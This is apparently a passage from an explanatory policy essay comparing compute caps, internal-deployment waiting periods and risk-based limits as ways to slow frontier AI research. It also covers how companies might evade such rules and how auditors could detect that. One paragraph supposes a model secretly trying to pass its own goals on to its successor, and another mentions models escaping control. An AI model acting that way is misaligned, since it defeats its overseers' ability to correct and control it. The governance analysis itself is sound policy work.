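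The objection may be overstated. The example treats the cap's effect as constant, but a real cap should slow research more as AI takes it over, because AI researchers also need chips. With a compute exponent of 0.45, cutting capability research's share of compute from 66 to 15 percent leaves it at about half its old pace while people do the work. Once AI does all of it, the same cut leaves less than a quarter. Extra time early on can also be valuable. Gan found that a late pause is clearly better than an early one only if researchers learn far more from the strongest models and early lessons also go out of date. As long as companies can't protect their models from theft, the AI Futures Project itself notes, spending longer at lower capability levels limits what rivals can steal.

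In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. They would ideally use both, with the cap slowing research immediately and the waiting period having more effect later. They think the two are close enough that people should push for whichever is much more politically feasible.

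### What each leaves free for safety

A cap on capability researchers' compute leaves safety researchers with their chips and can give them more, but it doesn't keep capability researchers from using the newest models as AI labour. A waiting period delays their access to this labour but leaves them all their compute for experiments. That is a serious weakness if Tadepalli is right that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He argues that his finding favours limits on research compute.

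Anthropic's version of the waiting period exempts safety research completely, so alignment researchers could use a new model while their capability colleagues waited. Their advantage would grow with the length of the wait. At the recent rate of about 17 points a year on the Epoch index, models improve by nearly 3 points in 60 days. Anthropic's engineers estimated that each point raises productivity by 9 percent, so the newer model's users would be about 27 percent more productive with a 60-day wait and about three times as productive with a nine-month wait. Even on that generous estimate, a 14-day wait would make them only about 6 percent more productive.

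Other designs give safety researchers less access to new models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes allowing only safety testing at first, for a period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. This guarantees that testers have time with each model before the company depends on it, which matters because some problems appear only when a model works for days or in large groups. But an alignment team that wanted to use the model as a research assistant would also have to wait. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, and would drop them if companies abused them.

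### How companies could evade a waiting period

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them large enough to count as a new model. In annawang's design, the company must compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the small steps add up. To start the waiting period, it must also send an auditor a short code calculated from the exact weights. If the company changes the weights, the code changes too, and the new version needs its own wait. Training can continue during the wait. Blocking it would encourage companies to test fewer versions and would let unused algorithmic improvements build up.

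A laboratory that can't use its own new model internally could also get around the limit by doing its research with a competitor's latest public model, or by letting outside users do the research and bring the results back in. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors therefore have to separate internal from external use and account for all of a company's chips. Otherwise, the company could run the restricted model on chips the auditors don't know about.

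A waiting period would still require auditing compute. Auditors enforcing a cap need to know how much compute goes to capability research in total, while those enforcing a waiting period need to know what the newest model is doing, and even a small amount of hidden use of that model could violate the waiting period. A cap requires a boundary between safety and capability research, and so does a waiting period unless it covers all research.

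### Limits that depend on assessed risk

Caps and waiting periods slow a careful company as much as a reckless one. An alternative is to restrict a company only when its models appear too dangerous. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Instead of a general cap on research compute, he favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. elifland and romeo report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also prefers blocking a model's internal use to moving compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

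In August, the AI Futures Project made much of the case for limiting risk instead of compute. Suppose a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model. A compute cap would let the company keep using the model, but more slowly, whereas a limit on risk would give it a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to choose AI designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor. They could move quickly while their models were fairly safe and save most of the delay for later, when it helps more.

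The project gave an illustrative limit for each company of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Even so, companies might find the 1 percent limit extremely hard to meet, according to the project.

In November, Westover argued that such limits are the wrong way to slow AI now. He considers a version in which a company must convince auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before using it. His main objection is that nobody knows how to make that case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval.

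He also argues that a perfect test of each model wouldn't be enough. Someone could steal a company's algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one itself. Waiting for clear danger also leaves little room for error, and the measures for slowing down may turn out to be weaker than expected. Companies might avoid testing their models on hacking tasks for fear of what the results would trigger. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other countries than slowing down today.

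The timing objection seems especially strong. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed covers the second half of the capability range in its last three months, so a six-week dispute over a risk assessment would use up half of that time. A fixed cap doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger early. The objection about judgement also applies to caps, because auditors have to make disputed decisions about which research counts. But an auditing error usually changes the pace of progress somewhat, while an error in a risk assessment can let a dangerous model into use.

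Westover's post is only a partial reversal for the AI Futures Project, which had already raised concerns about risk limits in August. The project listed them last because they would take the most preparation, and warned that companies could pressure assessors and that governments could use the limits to punish firms they disliked. Westover still wants a science of risk assessment to guide the pace of development. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether to impose other limits before that science exists.

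The two sides also differ less in their proposals than in their principles. Amodei's waiting period would apply regardless of the assessed risk, and the AI Futures Project would tighten or loosen its compute shares in response to capability measurements. A government could start with a fixed cap and a short waiting period, then adjust both as risk assessment improved. Any of these rules would require the same records of chip use. As Lifland points out, even a rule that stops training only when a company lacks the right safeguards requires a way to check whether training has stopped.
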